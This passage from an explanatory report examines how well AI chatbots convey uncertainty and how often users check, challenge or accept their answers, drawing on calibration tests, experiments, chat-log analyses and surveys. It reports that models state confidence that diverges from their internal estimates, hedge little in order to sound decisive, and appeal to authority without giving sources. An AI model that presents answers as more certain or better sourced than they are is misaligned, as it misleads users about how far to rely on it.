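where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and saying "25%" every time scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, which mostly gave probabilities near 25% or above 80%.

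The Brier score rewards correct answers as well as well-placed doubt, so it does not measure doubt alone. A quarter of the questions were also practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and users hardly need a warning about those. Still, the results show that the best of these models could express useful doubt when asked for a numerical confidence rating, and that users could not assume the same of a smaller model from the same company.

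Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. Before training, the model in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) stated an average confidence of about 93% when it was right and 84% when it was wrong. Only 24% of the answers it gave with at least 70% confidence were right, compared with 78% after training. As Steyvers and colleagues found, a model may already contain some of the information needed to state its confidence accurately. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models represent their likely accuracy quite well internally, but almost independently of the confidence they state. The researchers could bring the two closer together by adjusting the model's internal activity.

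Few users ask for a probability, though, and most read only ordinary prose. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes two 2025 studies of verbal hedging by models. Ulmer and colleagues found that models hedge little because they favour sounding helpful and decisive, and Eikema and colleagues found that models use hedging words inconsistently. People read plain statements as confident, according to research cited in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). A model can therefore be fairly good at estimating when it may be wrong and still give the user no sign of it in its wording.

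When a product does display a model's uncertainty, the way it does so affects how people use the answer. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word led people to agree with the AI more but did not help them find errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations within an answer led people to open fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the displayed uncertainty instead. With the medical questions, by contrast, first-person doubt led people to turn to the web more.

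*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems from a law school admission test or estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried showing a permanent warning not to rely on the AI, highlighting uncertain words, and giving advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but in general none made people better at judging when to rely on the AI. In some conditions, people became more confident after poor decisions about whether to rely on it.

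## What users do in recorded conversations

People in an experiment know that a researcher wants their judgment, which may make them more watchful than usual. To find out what users do when nobody asks for their judgment, Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, drawn from 98,007 conversations in two collections. ShareChat contains publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to let researchers collect.

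### Accepting, checking and challenging

A language model, Qwen3-30B, read each pair along with some of the earlier conversation and labelled the user's reply. Suppose the assistant says applications close on Friday. A user who asks "Are you sure?" or asks for the source is *checking*. A user who replies that the notice says Monday is *challenging*, whether or not the user is right. A user who goes on to ask which documents to attach is *accepting*. A reply that both asks for a source and offers a correction counts as challenging. The model set aside replies that did not engage with a checkable claim and replies that were too ambiguous to classify, such as a bare "ok".

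That left 368,644 replies to checkable answers. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them. The rate was higher in ShareChat (30.3%) than in WildChat (25.2%).

Users probably question a smaller share of all answers than the analysis found, because it covers only answers that received a reply and so leaves out people who believed an answer and closed the window. However, the records don't include checks made outside the chat. A user who confirms on the agency's website that the notice says Friday, then continues the conversation, counts as accepting the answer.

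The labels are also imperfect. One person reviewed 200 replies with each label and agreed with 92% of the "challenging" labels, 89% of the "checking" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. In the extreme case where all the replies wrongly labelled as accepting were really questions or objections, users would have questioned about 42% of the answers. Nobody measured how many questions the model missed.

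Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were right, so a user who disputes a correct answer counts the same as one who catches a mistake. The study therefore measures how often people visibly question answers, not how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Authority without an address

The assistants appealed to an outside authority, with phrases such as "research suggests", in 31.9% of the checkable answers, but gave a web address in only 1.33%.

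The true ratio is probably smaller. The researchers detected appeals to authority by matching word patterns, and only 67% of the roughly 20 matches they inspected were genuine. Adjusting for this lowers the share to about 21% and the ratio to about 16 to one. The exported records also omit sources that users may have seen. Perplexity displays sources beside its answers, but only 0.5% of its recorded answers contain a web address. Of its answers with wording that resembled a citation, 39.8% had no source anywhere in the record. The 1.33% therefore describes the records better than it describes what users saw.

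### Which answers people question

To find out which features of an answer go with questioning, Biswas and Lin used *relative risk ratios*. For checking, the ratio is

[P(check | feature) / P(accept | feature)] / [P(check | no feature) / P(accept | no feature)]

A ratio of 1 means that users check answers with the feature as often, relative to accepting them, as they check answers without it. The researchers adjusted the ratios for topic, answer length, model and how far the conversation had progressed.

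| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Words that express uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Appeal to an outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion that the user check | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Web address (with a coarser adjustment for the model) | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

In a hypothetical example, users accept 70 of 100 ordinary answers, check 12 and challenge 18. With the ratios for refusals, they would accept 54, check 17 and challenge 29, so the share they check or challenge would rise from 30% to 46%. With the ratios for uncertainty, it would rise only to 31%.

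The association here is weaker than the medical experiment might suggest, since expressions of doubt reduced agreement by several points there. The researchers counted any hedge anywhere in an answer, and 62% of Grok's answers contained one. Users may well ignore wording they see in most answers. The association also differed for technical help, where uncertainty went with slightly more checking (1.08) but less challenging (0.86).

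The result for refusals shows that users do not always question an answer out of vigilance. Someone may believe a refusal and still object to it because they want an answer.

Answers with a web address received more questions, which is more surprising because links slightly raised trust in experiments. Users may have doubted the claim before they saw the link. For example, a user might dispute a claim and ask for a source, then keep arguing after the assistant supplies a link. The adjustments do not account for earlier doubts, so the ratios cannot show that links make people suspicious.

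In ShareChat, users challenged answers with a visible reasoning trace more often than answers without one (a ratio of 1.50), but in WildChat they challenged them less often (0.86). The two collections contain different models and users, which could explain the reversal. This is another reason not to interpret these ratios as causal effects.

The features of an answer predicted the user's response poorly. When Biswas and Lin used them to predict the reply, they scored 0.551, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Predictions based on the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation were better but still poor, at 0.592.

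### Conversations full of questions

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In a tenth of the conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Technical conversations were the most likely to be in this group (14.0%), followed by searches for information (12.4%) and help with writing (5.2%). One likely reason is that people can test technical advice. A user who runs a piece of code and gets an error message has a specific problem to point to, while a slightly wrong claim in a draft letter produces no such message.

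After challenging one answer, users challenged the next in 34.6% of cases, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. To test whether the order mattered, Biswas and Lin shuffled the replies within each conversation. The difference fell only from about 25 points to 18, so most of it arose because some conversations contained many challenges throughout. The remaining six points or so could mean that catching one mistake makes people more suspicious of later answers, but they could also come from assistants that repeated a mistake after the user had pointed it out.

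The study grouped replies by conversation, not by person, so it cannot show whether some people are habitually sceptical or whether anyone would object when a conversation goes badly.

Conversations with Claude suggest that users question work less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a language model to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations from one week. About 12% produced something like an app or a document. In these, users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) but less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question the model's reasoning (3.1).

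Anthropic suggests that people may see no need to question polished work, which would fit the worry about smooth answers. It also acknowledges that facts matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen, and that people may test an app by running it outside the chat.

Users who continued the conversation after Claude's first response were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning, which is partly why Anthropic recommends continuing. The comparison doesn't show that continuing makes users more critical, because questioning Claude's reasoning is itself a way to continue, and longer conversations give users more chances to do it.

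### What people say about their checking

Surveys can cover checks that chat records miss, although they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Three recent ones give quite different pictures:

| Who answered | Check regularly | Check less often | Do not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work (University of Melbourne and KPMG) | 56% most of the time or always | 40% rarely or sometimes | 4% never |
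| Chatbot users (F-Secure) | 29.9% regularly | 34.6% only sometimes | 35.5% rarely or never |
| Language-model users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland (Ryser and colleagues) | 38% always | 51% depending on the situation | 11% never |

The first row comes from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), an international survey better known for another finding, that 66% of employees have relied on AI output without evaluating it. That includes 24% who said they did so rarely and 42% who did so sometimes or more often. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites the survey as showing that 66% rely on the output without verifying it, which makes this sound habitual even for those who rarely do it. An employee who checks nine answers in ten can truthfully belong to both the 56% and the 66%.

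The security company F-Secure (2026) found much less checking among chatbot users, although 89.5% of respondents considered checking fully or mostly their own responsibility. The company attributes this gap to automation bias, the tendency to become less watchful when a system's output seems fluent and confident. That may be true, but users may also decide that checking most answers is not worth the effort.

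In a survey across 27 markets, about 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the underlying news source, according to the Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only about 10% of people had used a chatbot for news in the past week, so the share of these users who click regularly may be closer to four in ten. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4% beside a figure for active users, as if 96% of them seldom clicked.

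Even so, four in ten is hard to reconcile with Pew's browsing data, which show that people clicked a link in Google's AI summaries on 1% of visits. This may be partly because the products differ and people who ask a chatbot about the news tend to be unusually interested in it. But Amy Ross Arguedas, who worked on the Reuters Institute survey, also warns that people may not remember what they do, or may report what they think sounds good.

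#### Why the accounts differ

Survey answers can differ from chat records even when people report honestly, because surveys describe people and chat records count replies. Suppose one in ten of a person's questions is for work, and they check every work answer but no others. They can honestly say they check whenever it matters, but they check only 10% of answers.

Much of the checking that people describe would also not appear in a chat record. In *College Students’ Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for Academic Tasks*, by Choi, Bak and colleagues, 25 American students explained how they assessed answers, mostly from ChatGPT in early 2023. They searched Google, tried the calculation or code, asked a classmate or expert, or compared the answer with what they knew. The students who used Copilot likewise planned to check with a search engine. Asking the chatbot again in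 different words was one of the few methods a chat record would capture.

People may also not think to check some kinds of output. Ryser and colleagues noticed that some participants who said they always verified the output also relied uncritically on summaries. Users may not see a summary of a document they supplied as a claim about the world, even though it can be just as wrong.

To measure how much people overstate their checking, researchers would need to survey users and follow the same users' chats and browsing. Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with chat logs. None of these studies surveyed and followed the same users, so the gap between a survey figure and the 28.7% from the chat records does not measure dishonesty.

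### Trust after a hallucination

Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people about their experience with hallucinations. Five had never used a language model and skipped the remaining questions. Of the rest, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor drop and 31% a large one.

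Some users had been sceptical from the start, and some may never have noticed a hallucination, so it would be hasty to conclude that half of the users forgave the errors. Others lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. One of them, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

Many participants trusted answers more when less was at stake. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but trusted it 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Lower stakes don't make an answer more likely to be right, but they do make it more reasonable to rely on. Someone who thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right can sensibly act on it when choosing a film but not when filling in a tax return.

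Others relied on intuition and checked only when an answer seemed strange. Ryser and colleagues recommend this, especially when a proper check isn't feasible, though they warn that intuition can mislead. Users can spot an absurd answer this way with almost no effort, but they will seldom spot a plausible hallucination.

#### Does experience make people more discerning?

After a bad experience, people may reject more answers, right and wrong alike, as they did when answers contradicted themselves. The workplace survey shows how hard it is to distinguish this caution from better judgement. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67% by 2024, while average trust fell slightly. In Brazil, the share who trusted it fell from 77% to 56%. The University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers think experience of errors probably led to a "healthy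 recalibration". But the survey did not test whether anyone had become better at recognising errors, and the newer users may have been more doubtful to begin with.

Employees with some AI training were more likely than others to say that they regularly engaged critically with AI output (53%, compared with 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63%, compared with 46%). The researchers found that more frequent use did not fully explain the second difference. Perhaps training makes people more critical of some answers and more comfortable relying on others, which would be good if they chose well. The survey can't show whether they did, because it didn't include answers known to be right or wrong.

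Anthropic (2026) reports in its March Economic Index that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. They may have learned to choose suitable tasks and describe them well. If so, they would get fewer wrong answers but would not necessarily be better at recognising them.

In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback taught people how much to rely on a model that was always right or always wrong. To learn to tell a single model's good answers from its bad ones, they would need feedback on both kinds and some visible difference between them.

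### When checking is worth the effort

If checking took no time, people would have little reason to skip it. In the student interviews, time was one of the main obstacles. One student would probably not evaluate an answer when in a hurry, and another, asked about cooking, said, "I would not care to check". A simple rule shows when such choices are reasonable. A check is worth making if

P(wrong) × P(check finds the error) × cost of the error > cost of the check

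Suppose that a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the check is worthwhile only when an error would waste more than 125 minutes or do equivalent financial or emotional harm. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the threshold falls to about half an hour. An overcooked dinner may do less harm than that, while a missed application deadline could do far more. As models improve, it becomes reasonable to check fewer answers, provided the remaining errors are no more harmful.

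The rule leaves out the risk that a check will lead someone to reject a correct answer. This risk makes a poor check even less worthwhile. The rule also requires an estimate of how often the model is wrong, which users seldom have.

Users who check an answer they cannot verify may have little chance of finding an error. For the parent with the pharmacology paper, that chance may be close to zero, so even an hour of reading could be wasted. A five-minute call to a pharmacist is much more likely to reveal a dangerous mistake. When the stakes are high, it can make more sense for users to ask someone who can judge the answer than to examine it more closely themselves.

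Choi and colleagues interviewed a student, P01, who used ChatGPT to correct LinkedIn posts because of weak English grammar. P01 could not easily check the grammar and judged the posts by their tone, asking for a simpler version when one sounded like Shakespeare. This was reasonable for a low-stakes task, since an undetected grammatical error would do little harm and P01's own grammar might well have been worse.

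When an error would affect someone else, skipping a check can be a sensible use of an employee's time but a bad decision for everyone affected. The employee saves five minutes, but a client may lose a day because of a wrong figure. In the workplace survey, 56% of employees who used AI said it had led them to make mistakes in their work, though 25% said this happened only rarely.

Checking answers can also help a user learn how often the model is wrong. This works best if the user picks the answers at random, since checking only suspicious ones would make the model seem wrong more often than it is. It also takes more checks than most people would expect. If a model is wrong 14% of the time, 20 random checks would still find no errors about one time in 20. The result applies only to similar questions, so 20 correct answers about spelling are weak evidence that an answer about medicine will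 be right.
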